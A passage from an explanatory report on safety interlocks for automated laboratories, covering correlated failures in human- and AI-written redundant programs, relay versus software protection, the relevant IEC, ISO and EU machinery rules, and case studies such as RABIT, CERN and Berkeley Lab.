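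Neither study shows that a second or third program is useless. In the 1986 experiment, the majority of three programs was wrong on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program. This is an 18-fold improvement, but it would have been roughly 600-fold if the programs had failed independently. The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and written mostly by students, so the exact figures may not apply to industrial software.

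Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. Of these, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. On nearly all of the 429, at least two programs in each of the three languages failed, so changing the language did little to prevent shared failures.

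Most of the faults were in two conditions that depended on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs tested the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them if the points are almost in line. The published averages imply that when one program failed, a second program chosen at random also failed at least 11% of the time, much more often than in 1986.

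Voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Much of this improvement probably came from outvoting one poor program, which accounted for more than half of all failures. Voting helped much less when programs shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

The result from the old missile problem has also appeared in code written by language models. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 224 programming problems to 12 language models, mostly small or older ones. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independence would have allowed, and only 27% when one model had written all three. Rewording the prompt made little difference. The programs were also more likely to fail together on extreme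 inputs, such as the largest value a problem allowed, which matters because a safety layer has to handle conditions near the limits. A laboratory that has one model write both its control program and its safety program should therefore expect a higher b than if it used two different models.

These experiments probably overstate b for a simple safety program, because every program in them had to solve the same difficult problem. A program that checks whether a flask is above 120 °C doesn't need the code that plans the heating, so many mistakes in the control program have no counterpart in the safety program. The experiments are a better guide when the safety program has to repeat a complex calculation, such as predicting whether a robot arm will hit something.

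Unlike an aircraft in flight, laboratory equipment can usually stop. The Swedish state railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red whenever the programs disagreed. With this arrangement, the programs cause harm only if both make the same dangerous mistake at once.

### Is hardware safer?

In 1968 General Motors asked suppliers for a device to replace the relay panels in its car plants, which electricians had to rewire whenever production changed. The first programmable logic controllers (PLCs) followed a year later. They took over control functions first, and manufacturers later added duplicated processors and self-tests to produce safety PLCs. It is unclear how many accelerators and other research facilities have moved their personnel protection from relays to PLCs, or whether this changed their accident rates.

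Engineers who keep computers out of personnel protection have a strong argument. A circuit of three relays has only eight combinations of positions, so someone can test them all in an afternoon. Nobody can change the circuit over a network or break it with an update.

Hardware does fail, though. A switch can stick, and a relay contact that interrupts a large current can draw an arc that welds it shut, so the current continues after the relay gets the signal to open. Designers often put two relays in series so that either can cut the power. They also use relays with mechanically linked contacts, in which a welded power contact holds a second contact open and blocks the next start.

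Without such monitoring, a stuck part goes unnoticed until someone tests the safety layer or needs it. This gives a simple estimate of p. If a part develops a dangerous fault r times a year, and someone tests and repairs it every T years, then:

```
p ≈ r × T / 2
```

The formula divides by two because a fault that appears at a random time is present, on average, for half of the interval between tests. A relay that fails dangerously once in 50 years has r = 0.02, so a yearly test gives p = 0.01, and a test every six months halves p. Repeating the same test on a program doesn't help in this way, because a test that missed a flaw the first time will usually miss it again.

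Hardware can also have design errors, and people can defeat it, as with the disconnected door interlock in South Korea. A safety PLC makes some of these problems easier to detect, for example by preventing startup if a door switch hasn't opened for a week. But it can also make the interlock easier to bypass if anyone with a password can change its program.

A fixed circuit also cannot evaluate conditions as complex as a program can. The case for hardware is therefore strongest where a few switches can detect the danger, as with many ovens, pumps and doors.

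### IEC 61508 and its safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. It covers relays as well as safety PLCs. Standards for particular industries build on it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery.

The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each of which sets a range for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the range applies to its probability of failure on demand, which is p in the formula. If it has to act more often or continuously, the range applies to its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

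| Level | Failures on demand, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demands |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in 10 demands, and SIL 2 as at most one in 100. The level applies to the whole function, from the sensor to the final element. If a SIL 3 safety PLC cuts the power through a single relay that fails on one demand in 50, the function reaches only SIL 1.

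These ranges work well for random hardware failures, which engineers can estimate from experience with many identical parts, but not for mistakes in a program. For software, the standard instead requires particular methods of specifying, writing and testing it, which become stricter at higher levels. A SIL 3 rating for software therefore means that its developers followed the methods required at that level, not that anyone has shown it to fail on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

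Leveson complains that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether a program meets its requirements, rather than on finding the right requirements. This is a serious weakness for complex functions, but it matters less for a function with one sensor and one limit, because its requirement fits in a sentence that a chemist can check.

A higher SIL also does little to reduce b. In the first example, moving from the bottom of SIL 2 to the bottom of SIL 3 reduces p from 0.01 to 0.001, but with b = 0.1, the average time between accidents increases only from 18 to 20 years. If a laboratory buys a certified safety PLC but feeds it from the controller's own sensor, b remains high even though p is low.

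A third edition of the standard is nearly finished. Voting on Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). *Standards Development*, a page by the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new Part 1 distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and how well its developers have guarded against systematic mistakes. According to the publisher's description of *The Safety Critical Systems Handbook*, the update also adds requirements on common-cause failures.

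### Trapped keys at Princeton

Large research facilities show how designers combine the two approaches. FLARE, at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, is an experiment on how magnetic fields in a plasma break and reconnect. Its capacitor banks store about 6 megajoules, and most of them can charge to 20,000 volts, so people must stay away from the high-voltage equipment when it is live.

*The FLARE Facility* (Ji, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an interlock that relies on trapped keys. The system releases the keys to the test cell only after it has physically locked out the hazardous energy. Before anyone can turn the power back on, staff must search the room, account for everyone and secure the room. Several people can enter at once, each with a personal key. The designers omitted the usual emergency key behind glass because people could use it to bypass the sequence. Anyone inside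 can still leave within one or two seconds by pressing an exit button.

FLARE is only partly hardwired, however. A programmed controller supervises the interlock and switches all the outputs off if it loses contact with its remote units. The interlock also shares a software framework, EPICS, with the experiment's control system, and shared software of this kind can create a common-cause failure. It is unclear how much of the interlock would still work if EPICS failed. But the keys protect people against some faults in the program, because a key that someone is carrying cannot be in its lock, whatever the software does.

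### A programmable interlock at CERN

Valentini, Munoz Codoceo and Ninin (*Versatile Service for the Protection of Experimental Areas at CERN*, 2017) designed an interlock for a room with ten powerful lasers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The lasers can run in closed or open boxes. When the boxes are open, the room's doors stay locked and only a few experts may enter, using a personal code. The interlock must also cut the power to each laser separately and control the warning signs and sirens. The risk assessment required a hundredfold reduction in risk, which the team treated as SIL 2.

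The team decided that this logic, together with reading staff badges and checking access rights, was too complex for relays. In its first prototype, an ordinary industrial controller managed access, while certified safety modules ran the interlocks on their own logic, which keeps running if the controller fails. But each module had only eight inputs and eight outputs, so the ten lasers needed five modules, and dividing the program among them was laborious.

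The team therefore moved the interlock logic into a programmable chip inside the ordinary controller and kept one safety module to supervise it. The module sends test signals to the input units and checks that the chip regularly signals that it is still running. It also checks for a fault signal, which the chip's program sends if its internal values stop making sense. If any of these checks fails, the module opens a relay that cuts the power to all the lasers.

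Valentini and colleagues calculated that the checks lower the chance of a dangerous hardware failure from 1.07% to 0.37% a year, or about one failure in 270 years. Judging by the failure rates they used, the checks detect about 65% of dangerous hardware failures. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from single input or output channels that get stuck on, which the checks cannot detect.

The calculation leaves out the door sensors, the relays and any mistakes in the program. Valentini and colleagues write that software causes more failures than hardware in any system, so the true interval is probably well below 270 years. The safety module would detect that the chip had stopped, but not that it was correctly following a faulty rule. The first prototype would have separated control and protection more, but the team abandoned it because of the number of modules and the programming effort.

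Plain switches might have handled part of the job. The main rule is that the lasers may run only if all the boxes are closed or both doors are closed. A designer could wire the box switches in series, do the same with the door switches, and connect the two chains in parallel to the relay that supplies the lasers. This circuit would need no program and would still work if the controller failed. However, experts have to walk in while the boxes are open, and the circuit would shut down the lasers each time unless it had a timed bypass. If that bypass stuck, the protection would be lost.

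A safety PLC is a reasonable choice for exceptions like this one. It can pass all five tests of independence if it has its own sensors and relay and the controller cannot change its program, although its requirements may still contain mistakes. An oven with a single temperature limit has no such exceptions, so a fixed cut-out is simpler to test and has fewer ways to fail.

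## What do standards and law require of laboratory equipment?

Most standards and laws require equipment to stay safe when something in it fails, and let the designer choose how. Either a relay or a well-made program can comply. Which rules apply depends on what the equipment does, who built it and which country it is in. Nearly all of them deal with one product at a time, whereas a self-driving laboratory uses one program to control many products.

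Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer makes them binding. In the EU, authorities presume that a product meets a law if it follows a "harmonised" standard that supports that law. ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, sell their standards. IEC charges 250 Swiss francs for one 67-page part of its laboratory series, and that part is no longer in force. A research group checking its own platform may have to buy several.

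### Laboratory instruments: the IEC 61010 series

The general standard for laboratory instruments is IEC 61010-1, *Safety requirements for electrical equipment for measurement, control, and laboratory use* (2010). Further parts add requirements for particular equipment, and one instrument can fall under several. For example, a heating plate with a stirrer comes under the parts on heating (2-010) and on mixing and stirring (2-051). Centrifuges (2-020), X-ray cabinets (2-091) and automatic laboratory equipment (2-081) each have their own part.

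Under this series, equipment must remain safe in a "single fault condition". A draft amendment that IEC circulated in March 2025 defines this as a condition in which one means of protection is defective, or one fault is present that could create a hazardous situation. If the fault unavoidably causes others, they all count as one fault.

This definition covers some common-cause failures. If a processor freezes and disables the limit check, that counts as a single fault, and the plate has to remain safe. The definition does not cover two unrelated faults. If a safety relay sticks unnoticed and the triac shorts a year later, a plate that passed every single-fault test could still start a fire. A laboratory therefore has to keep testing the safety layer after buying a compliant instrument.

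The 2010 standard requires that a single fault in an interlock protecting the operator either cannot cause a hazard or is unlikely to occur during the equipment's life. The second option suits a switch with a long record of reliability. It is a poor basis for trusting a program, since AECL wrongly considered dangerous computer errors extremely unlikely.

The draft amendment deals with software more directly. It defines "safety function" and "software", which includes firmware, and adds references to IEC 61508 and two standards for machine controls, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849. Intertek's *IEC 61010 Series*, a fact sheet from a testing company, lists interlocks and safety-related controls among the updated requirements. The European version is due in March 2027.

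Under the draft, if a device detects a dangerous level and then sounds an alarm or shuts equipment down, IEC 61010-1 applies only together with another standard on performance and reliability. If no such standard exists, the manufacturer has to assess the risk. A laboratory that buys a separate gas detector to shut down a reactor should therefore ask for more than a statement that the detector complies with IEC 61010-1.

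Part 2-120 of the series, which IEC published in 2016, did cover linked machines. It dealt with hazards from moving parts, including those of assemblies "arranged and controlled so that they function as an integral whole", a description that fits many automated laboratories. IEC withdrew it in April 2020, and the Estonian standards body EVS withdrew its edition of the European version in September 2021. The 2025 draft lists no part on machinery hazards.

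### Over-temperature classes for ovens

Makers of laboratory ovens often give an over-temperature class from the German standard DIN 12880. The class describes a protective device separate from the oven's temperature controller.

| Class | What the device does above its limit | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts the heating at a limit fixed by the maker | The oven and its surroundings |
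| 2 | Cuts the heating at a limit set by the user, until someone resets it | The samples as well |
| 3.1 | Takes over and holds the oven at a limit set by the user | The samples as well |

Classes 3.2 and 3.3 cover protection against low temperatures and against both extremes.

The classes serve different purposes, so a higher class number does not mean a safer oven. A class 1 device protects the oven, but its fixed limit may be far above the temperature at which a solvent ignites. A class 3.1 device keeps the oven running when the controller fails, which can save a week-long experiment but may also let the failure go unnoticed. For unattended work with flammable material, class 2 fits HSE's advice against trips that reset themselves.

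The next edition of the IEC standard for climatic chambers and other temperature-conditioning equipment is still a draft. Its fault tests include failures of heating devices, solenoid valves and temperature control. Such tests show whether the protection works when the controller fails, which an ordinary check of the set temperature cannot show.

### Machines and robots: ISO 13849 and ISO 10218

ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls, whether those parts are relays or software. It grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e. Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2.

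The standard also sorts designs into categories by how they respond to faults. In Category 3, a single fault must not disable the safety function, and in Category 4, neither must a build-up of undetected faults. Two-channel designs must score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failure, such as separating the wiring and using different technologies. The score covers what the two safety channels share with each other (β), but not what they share with the control system (b).

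ISO 10218, both parts of which were revised in 2025, applies these ideas to industrial robots. Part 1 is for the robot's maker, and Part 2 is for the integrator, who builds the robot into a working cell. In a laboratory, an arm that limits its force enough to bump into a person harmlessly can still injure them if its gripper is holding a needle or an open flask of acid. The arm's maker cannot know what it will carry, so the integrator has to assess the whole application.

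### What medical accelerators must have now

The current standard for medical electron accelerators, IEC 60601-2-1, requires two dose-monitoring systems. Each must be able to end the treatment on its own, and a fault in one must not affect the other. If a fault could make the beam many times stronger than its rated maximum, the accelerator also needs a beam monitor whose circuit is independent of the one that measures the dose rate.

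The second requirement resembles the single-pulse shutdown circuit that AECL added to the Therac-25 after the accidents. It is needed because two dose monitors can saturate together, as the ion chambers did in Tyler. The standard allows software in safety functions but requires protection that keeps working when one monitoring system fails.

No equivalent standard covers home-built laboratory platforms as a class. An accelerator maker has to show that independent monitors can stop the beam, but a research group that builds a heated flow reactor may have no regulator reviewing its safeguards.

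### The EU Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), an industry appeal published by CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, sought a delay for part of the regulation. The EU amended the regulation in July 2026 without changing the date, and a Northern Ireland Assembly document about the amendment still gives 20 January 2027.

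Machinery here generally means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, with a drive system. This covers robot arms and centrifuges, but not an oven with no moving parts.

The regulation does not allow faults in a control system's hardware or logic, or errors in its logic, to lead to a hazardous situation. Errors in logic include the programming errors that AECL left out of its 1983 fault tree. The section on control systems does not require a hardwired circuit or a second computer. But a manufacturer that relies on one program for both control and safety has to show that errors in that program can't cause harm, which is much harder than showing that a separate cut-out works.

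Some requirements come close to the five tests of independence:

- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.
- Connecting another device, including one that communicates remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- A machine that has stopped may restart only when someone deliberately operates a control. In automatic mode it may restart by itself, but only if this creates no hazard.
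- If a part of an interlocked guard is missing or fails, the machine must stop or refuse to start.
- The machine must record interventions in its software. A log of the versions of safety software uploaded must cover five years.

The log's legal purpose is narrower than accident investigation, because authorities can request it only to check that the machine complies.

The definition of "safety component" includes software sold separately to carry out a safety function, if its failure would endanger people and the machine can run without it. A command gate sold to keep a robot arm away from people could qualify. Scheduling software that only decides which sample goes next would not. Neither would a gate that a laboratory writes for itself, because nobody has placed it on the market. If a machine relies on that gate for safety, the requirements for control systems still apply to the gate as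 part of the machine.

### Machine learning in safety functions

The regulation puts safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in its strictest group, along with machines that have such systems built in. An independent body must assess everything in this group, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. Ordinary logic units for safety functions, such as safety PLCs, are in a less strict group.

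The regulation's 38 definitions do not include "self-evolving", so the term's scope is unclear. It clearly seems to cover a camera system that keeps learning while it watches for hands near a robot. It is less clear whether the term covers a system that was trained at the factory to recognise hands and has not changed since, although either system can fail to recognise a hand in an unfamiliar glove.

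The group covers only machine learning that performs a safety function. A language model that plans experiments does not belong in it merely because its plans could be dangerous. If the laboratory also relies on that model to recognise and block dangerous plans, the model performs a safety function, and the case for assessing it is much stronger.

Before the July 2026 amendment, a machine with AI in a safety function could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act. Under the amendment, the Commission must write the relevant AI Act requirements into the Machinery Regulation, through further legal acts that must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French occupational-safety body, explains that manufacturers should then need one assessment instead of two, but that the effect will depend on what those acts contain.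 In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards that support the AI Act to show compliance.

The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page by a compliance-software company, reports that national and industry experts endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guidance on 5 November 2026, including one on cybersecurity and the safety of control systems. The drafts on AI in safety functions were not yet fully approved. Manufacturers will probably start applying the regulation before that guidance exists, and the guidance will not be legally binding.

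International standards are at a similar stage. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, describes ways of using AI in or around safety functions but sets no requirements. It distinguishes between AI that makes decisions within a safety function, AI outside the function that could still affect it indirectly, and AI separated from the function well enough that it cannot affect it. A planner behind an independent safety layer would belong in the last group, but not if it could raise the layer's temperature limit. ISO and IEC have since been developing a specification with requirements, TS 22440, which was still in draft in 2025.

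### The exclusion for research machinery

The Machinery Regulation does not apply to machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories". This exclusion is too narrow to exempt most home-built platforms, according to the European Commission's guide to the 2006 directive, which had almost the same wording.

Lawmakers thought it unreasonable to impose the full requirements on equipment made for a particular project. The guide therefore limits the exclusion to equipment used only for the duration of the projects it was built for. The exclusion does not cover machinery permanently installed for general research, or machinery in laboratories that do other work, such as routine testing.

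A rig that a doctoral student builds for one set of reactions and then dismantles is probably exempt, but a self-driving laboratory that runs successive campaigns for different users probably isn't, even if every user is a researcher. Many platforms start as a rig for one project and become shared as other groups ask to use them. The guide doesn't explain when such a platform loses its exemption, and it doesn't bind courts.

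The regulation counts anyone who builds machinery and puts it into service for their own use as its manufacturer. Without the exemption, a university that builds a permanent robotic platform would therefore have to assess the platform's risks and show that it complies, just as a company selling it would. Even an exempt platform remains subject to workplace-safety law, which protects the people who use it regardless of how it was built.

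### The position in the United States

The United States has no direct equivalent of the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly regulates employers. Its laboratory standard covers exposure to hazardous chemicals and requires a written plan for controlling it, but does not specify how to build interlocks.

Under OSHA's general rule on locking out energy during servicing, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices do not count as isolating a machine. A stop command from a program would not count either, so somebody has to disconnect the power itself. OSHA also generally requires electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised testing laboratory, but it exempts custom-made equipment if the maker has determined from test data that it is safe. A laboratory that builds its own platform may have to produce that data itself.

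The Department of Energy has stricter rules for the accelerators it funds. Its Order 420.2D requires each facility to assess its hazards and define its operating limits. The department's radiation-protection rules also require physical controls at entrances to areas with high dose rates. One accepted control is a device that automatically prevents the source from operating while someone is inside. These rules focus on what the protection achieves and allow both relays and safety PLCs.

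### Certified instruments under uncertified software

Suppose a laboratory uses uncertified scheduling software to connect a certified oven, a certified robot arm and a certified syringe pump. The software commands the arm to take a still-hot flask of solvent out of the oven, then commands the pump to add a reagent. The flask catches fire, even though each instrument works as designed. The danger comes from the order and timing of the commands, which none of the three manufacturers could have tested.

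In the EU, the requirements depend first on whether the three instruments form one machine. The legal definition of machinery includes assemblies that are arranged and controlled "so that they function as an integral whole" to achieve the same end. The oven, arm and pump plausibly meet this definition because one program coordinates them. Instruments that only send their results to the same database probably don't.

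If the platform is one machine and the research exclusion does not apply, the laboratory that joined the instruments for its own use is the manufacturer of the whole machine. Its risk assessment must cover how the instruments interact. The stop controls must also stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running, so an emergency stop on the robot may have to stop the pump as well. The emergency stop must not create new risks, so it cannot simply cut all power where a reaction needs stirring or cooling.

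The regulation is less clear about adding a scheduler to an existing machine. It treats a change as a "substantial modification" only if the original manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes one of two kinds of protection necessary. The first is a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety controls, and the second is a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough. A software update that makes a robot arm move through a space where people work could meet all these conditions. A scheduler that creates a chemical hazard might need only a separate temperature cut-out, so it might fall outside the definition even though it makes the platform more dangerous.

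For platforms that the research exclusion covers, and for most platforms in the United States, the laboratory is mainly responsible, as an employer, for keeping its staff safe. No outside body has to examine the combined system before it runs. The instruments' certificates do not cover that system, and the supplier of the scheduling software may never have offered it as a safety product. Unless a contract names an integrator, the researcher who wrote the script connecting the instruments may be the one who decides whether the platform has an adequate safety layer.

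## How do automated laboratories guard their instruments today?

Researchers who write scripts to control laboratory instruments rarely start with unprotected machines. Most heating plates and ovens have built-in cut-outs, which mainly protect against an instrument failing to carry out a command. Some laboratories add a program that checks each command before it reaches the instrument, mainly to catch mistaken commands. Published descriptions cover only a handful of installations, so they show what is possible more reliably than what is typical.

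### What a remote command can override

The IKA plate accepts a target of up to 310 °C and a command to start the heater through its serial or USB port, but no listed command changes the safety limit. If a script sets the target to 310 °C by mistake, the plate should stop heating at that limit, give or take 10 degrees. A RESET command returns the plate to "normal operating mode". IKA tells users to clear errors with the main switch, so a laboratory should check that RESET can't clear a trip. Software updates use the same port, and it is unclear whether an update could affect the safety circuit.

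The plate sends data only when the computer requests it, even after a fault. If the safety circuit trips overnight, a script that does not request data will go on to the next step, such as sending a robot arm to collect a flask that never reached its set temperature. The watchdog timer is also optional and starts only when the computer sends a particular command, so the script runs without it if the author forgot to include that command.

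According to IKA, a user can test the safety circuit by heating the plate above 100 °C, turning the temperature limit down as far as it will go, and checking that an error appears. A script can't turn the screw that sets the limit, so even a fully automated laboratory needs a person to run this test from time to time. The plate also tests its own safety relay and reports an error if the relay does not open.

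Ovens vary more in their safeguards. On the M series from the German manufacturer BINDER (2024), the user sets the over-temperature limit on the same touchscreen as the target temperature. The user can set the limit as a fixed temperature ("Limit" mode) or as a number of degrees above the target, so that it moves whenever the target does ("Offset" mode). BINDER recommends Offset mode with a margin of 5 degrees, but warns that this mode provides no fixed, independent limit.

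Suppose a program sets the target to 240 °C instead of the intended 40 °C. In Limit mode, a limit of 45 °C stays fixed, and the oven stops heating soon after passing it. In Offset mode, the limit rises with the target to 245 °C, and the oven heats its contents to 240 °C. Offset mode still protects against a heater that runs past its target, but not against a wrong target. Limit mode is therefore safer for an oven that takes its targets from a script, although someone has to adjust the limit for each new experiment. That person may also need to change BINDER's factory passwords, which are "1" for users and "2" for administrators.

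Some ovens also have a temperature limit that users cannot change through a menu. A data sheet from Memmert (2025), another German manufacturer, lists a mechanical limiter that switches off the heating about 20 degrees above the oven's nominal temperature. The oven also has an electronic limit that the user selects on the display, and a third that automatically follows the target temperature. The mechanical limiter is a class 1 device, so it protects the oven rather than its contents.

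Opening the door of the BINDER oven turns off the heater and fan, and closing it turns them back on. This is convenient when a robot arm loads samples all night, but the heating also restarts if a flask has tipped over inside. The oven also resumes its previous state after a power cut. A laboratory with a door switch on an enclosed robot or liquid handler should check whether the machine waits for a person's permission to move after the door closes, and whether a program can give that permission instead.

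### RABIT: rules for a whole bench

None of these protections covers interactions between instruments. The Hein Lab at the University of British Columbia uses a robot arm, a powder-weighing device, a syringe pump, a centrifuge, a shaker and a hot plate for organic chemistry. Researchers control them with short Python scripts. Although each instrument followed its commands correctly, the powder device's glass door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it before the arm moved in.

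*RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a command gate for such scripts. Its rules came from three months of recorded commands, from checks already scattered through researchers' scripts, and from the researchers themselves. Eleven rules should suit most laboratories. For example, the arm may not enter a device whose door is closed, and a temperature or stirring speed may not exceed a preset threshold. Four more are specific to the Hein Lab, such as the rule that liquid may be added to a container only if it already holds a solid.

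RABIT keeps a record of the state of the bench, including which doors are open and whether the arm is holding something. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it starts, and postconditions, which should be true afterwards:

```
Action:         move the arm into the powder device
Precondition:   the device's door is open
Postcondition:  the arm is inside the device
```

A tracing program intercepts each command as the Python script runs, and RABIT then takes four steps:

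1. It compares the preconditions with the recorded state, and stops the experiment if they are not met.
2. If the command moves the arm, it checks the path for collisions in a simulator. Without a simulator, it checks only the destination.
3. It lets the command through to the instrument.
4. It asks the instruments for their actual state, and stops the experiment if this differs from the expected one.

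The last step can reveal a malfunction only if the instrument reports its state correctly, and a plate with a slipped probe does not. The tracing program also detects only commands from the Python scripts, so it would miss a command sent by another program or entered with the instrument's own knobs.

Stopping an experiment can also be dangerous. RABIT halts the script, which does not by itself turn off a heater already on. Wattoo and colleagues warn that the arm may be left holding a volatile substance where someone could bump into it. They stopped the experiment in every case because the Hein Lab preferred it, but they suggest that other laboratories may need a different safe state.

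### What RABIT caught and missed

The team first broke each rule on purpose, using the simulator and a test bench with cheap robot arms and cardboard or toy instruments. RABIT detected every violation, as expected, since the tests matched the rules. In a harder test, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and made 16 potentially unsafe changes to the scripts. RABIT caught 8 of them at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13 with the help of the simulator.

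The faults it missed at first had several causes:

| Fault | Why RABIT missed it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms collided | Each arm had its own coordinates, and converting between them gave an average error of 3 cm | Let one arm move at a time, or give each its own zone |
| The arm carried on without a vial | The gripper had no sensor to show whether it held anything | None yet; a pressure sensor or camera could help |
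| A vial in the gripper hit the bench and broke | RABIT ignored the extra length that a held vial adds to the arm | Include the held object in the calculation |
| An arm skipped a move it could not compute | The arm reported no error | Check the path in the simulator |

RABIT would probably do worse against new mistakes than its final score of 13 out of 16, or 81%, because the team improved it after seeing these ones. The original score of eight is a better guide, although 16 faults from one person are too few for a reliable rate. Wattoo and colleagues caution against treating their figure as the chance of catching unsafe behaviour in practice. The instruments' built-in protections and the scripts' own checks also stayed on during the tests, so the score does not show how RABIT would perform alone.

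The modified version caught all six faults that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of three that would have wasted materials. It raised no false alarms. Without the simulator, it added about 0.03 seconds to each command, too little to notice. With the simulator, it added about two seconds and more than doubled the running time, so the team considered the simulator practical only for testing until they had made it faster.

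One Hein Lab researcher spent about three hours describing the instruments in RABIT's configuration files, and the team spent another four correcting them. The researcher had entered a minus sign instead of a plus in one location, and formatting mistakes made RABIT misread some of the instruments. An error of this kind could lead RABIT to approve a movement that causes a collision. The researcher needed help to set RABIT up, but recommended it for training newcomers and for building or changing experiments.

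RABIT does not account for people near the equipment. This issue came up when the team visited the university's Berlinguette Lab, where staff were worried about the safety of both people and instruments. The lab had once used safety sensors but gave them up because of possible malfunctions and frequent false alarms. Without sensors, RABIT could check the order of its commands but could not detect a person approaching a moving arm.

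### A laser shutter that closes by software command

A hardwired interlock can also work well and still be too disruptive to use. *A low-cost and reliable laser shutter interlock using a software-command interface* (2022) describes a British laboratory laser with an interlock in series with its power supply. Opening the enclosure stops the laser at once, and it then has to restart and warm up before it is stable again. Researchers who often open the enclosure may be tempted to override the interlock.

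The laser also has a shutter inside its head, which blocks the beam while the laser keeps running. The shutter is normally closed and falls shut under gravity. A user can operate it from a handheld controller, or a computer can do so with text commands over a serial link. The laboratory built a box for about £75 that uses a small microcontroller to send the "close" command when the enclosure opens.

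The microcontroller has no operating system or network connection and does only this job. It checks a switch on the enclosure every 20 milliseconds. In the simpler of two possible circuits, a closed enclosure connects an input pin to ground. An open enclosure or a broken wire lets the pin's voltage rise, so the program treats a broken wire as an open enclosure. The shutter starts to close within 32 milliseconds. To reopen the shutter, someone must close the enclosure and press a button on the box. A capacitor stores enough charge to send one last "close" command if the box loses power.

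The sensing side is therefore fail-safe against a broken wire, but closing the shutter requires a working serial link and a laser that responds to it. The first four results in the table come from the published design, and the others follow from how the circuit works.

| Failure or event | Does the interlock block the beam? |
|---|---|
| Someone opens the enclosure | Yes |
| The wire to the enclosure switch breaks | Yes |
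| The box loses power | Yes, if the last command gets through |
| Someone tries to open the shutter from the handheld controller while the enclosure is open | Yes, the box overrides the controller |
| The enclosure switch sticks shut, or its wire shorts to ground | No, the box reads the enclosure as closed |
| The serial cable comes loose | No, the command never arrives |
| The microcontroller freezes with the shutter open | No, nothing sends the command |
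| The laser's electronics stop responding to commands | No |
| The shutter jams open | No |

The box monitors both the shutter and the enclosure, so its program could detect if the shutter failed to close. But the box has no second way to stop the beam. The laser's hardwired power interlock could provide one. If the shutter had its own position sensor, a separate timer relay could cut the laser's power whenever the shutter was still open a moment after the enclosure opened. The laser would then have to warm up again only when the shutter had failed.

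Without this backup, whether the box makes people safer than the hardwired interlock depends on how often they would bypass the original.

### Separate protection boxes at Berkeley Lab

Interlocks were also inconvenient at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory in California. Its Advanced Light Source produces intense X-rays for experiments at many stations, called beamlines. The interlocks protect equipment there, for example from overheating. Even a small change for one experiment often meant editing the main interlock program and retesting the whole system, which usually took several weeks. By then the researchers sometimes no longer needed the change, but it stayed in the program permanently.

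Berkeley Lab is piloting small, separate interlock boxes based on a design from the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF) in France, which has more than 400 in use. Each box contains a programmable logic controller with ready-made code. Users connect thermocouples, valves or relays to its front panel and set the conditions in a graphical program. Within a few days, staff had one box ready to protect a beamline's main chamber from a problem with its liquid-injection system. Ten more are ready to install.

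Dividing the interlocks into boxes saves time and also improves safety, because a mistake in one box is unlikely to affect another experiment. It also puts the logic outside the experiment's control program. The software tracks changes and controls who can make them, which matters because a researcher can now alter an interlock in minutes without the full retest that the old system required. Berkeley Lab plans to add a small display from which staff at the beamline can reset or disable the interlock. They can look at the equipment first, but they might also disable the interlock to finish a run.

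The box switches power through a solid-state relay, which the engineers chose for its reliability and protected against voltage surges. Relays of this type can fail as a short circuit, like the triac in a hot plate, so it would be sensible to add a mechanical contactor for a heater that could start a fire. These boxes protect equipment, and Berkeley Lab does not suggest in its description that people should rely on them for their safety.

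### Software interlocks with other layers behind them

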